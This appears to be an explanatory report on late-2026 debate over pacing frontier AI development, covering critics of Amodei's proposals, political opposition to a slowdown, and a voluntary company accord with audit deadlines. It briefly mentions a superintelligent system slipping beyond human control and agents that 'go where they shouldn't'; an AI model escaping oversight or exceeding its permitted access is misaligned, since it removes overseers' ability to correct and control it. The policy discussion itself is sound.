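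Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but much too small. His group, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

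They disagree mainly about how much longer alignment research will take. If one or two more years would be enough, American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months, could provide a useful part of that time. If it will take ten, a domestic slowdown would use up the lead long before researchers had finished. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

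Other critics think the proposals go too far. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He has a point about fixed costs, since an audit that is cheap for Anthropic could ruin a startup. Lawmakers could ease this burden by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But safety advocates worry about smaller models too, because people can download them and remove their protections.

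President Trump also opposed the calls for a slowdown. His administration doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with profit and competition between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for stock market listings that could break records, although OpenAI postponed its own until at least 2027 while it worked on safety. The concern about China and Sacks's concern about startups are reasons to think that slowing down would do harm or that a rival would use the time, not that AI is less dangerous.

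### What governments and companies had agreed by December

On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By the end of November, when Amodei published his second essay, Congress had passed none of the laws he wanted. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded the same day by proposing shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far enough beyond human understanding, a view more pessimistic than the hope that AI is low-risk allows.

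Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Google had released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan. If the count is right, at least one major competitor was still releasing models quickly while Anthropic waited.

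In December, officials met the companies that had signed the accord and set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. A committee of each company's board should also meet by then to review whether the company is keeping to the accord. These measures might catch more agents that go where they shouldn't, but none of them limits how fast a company can train its next model.
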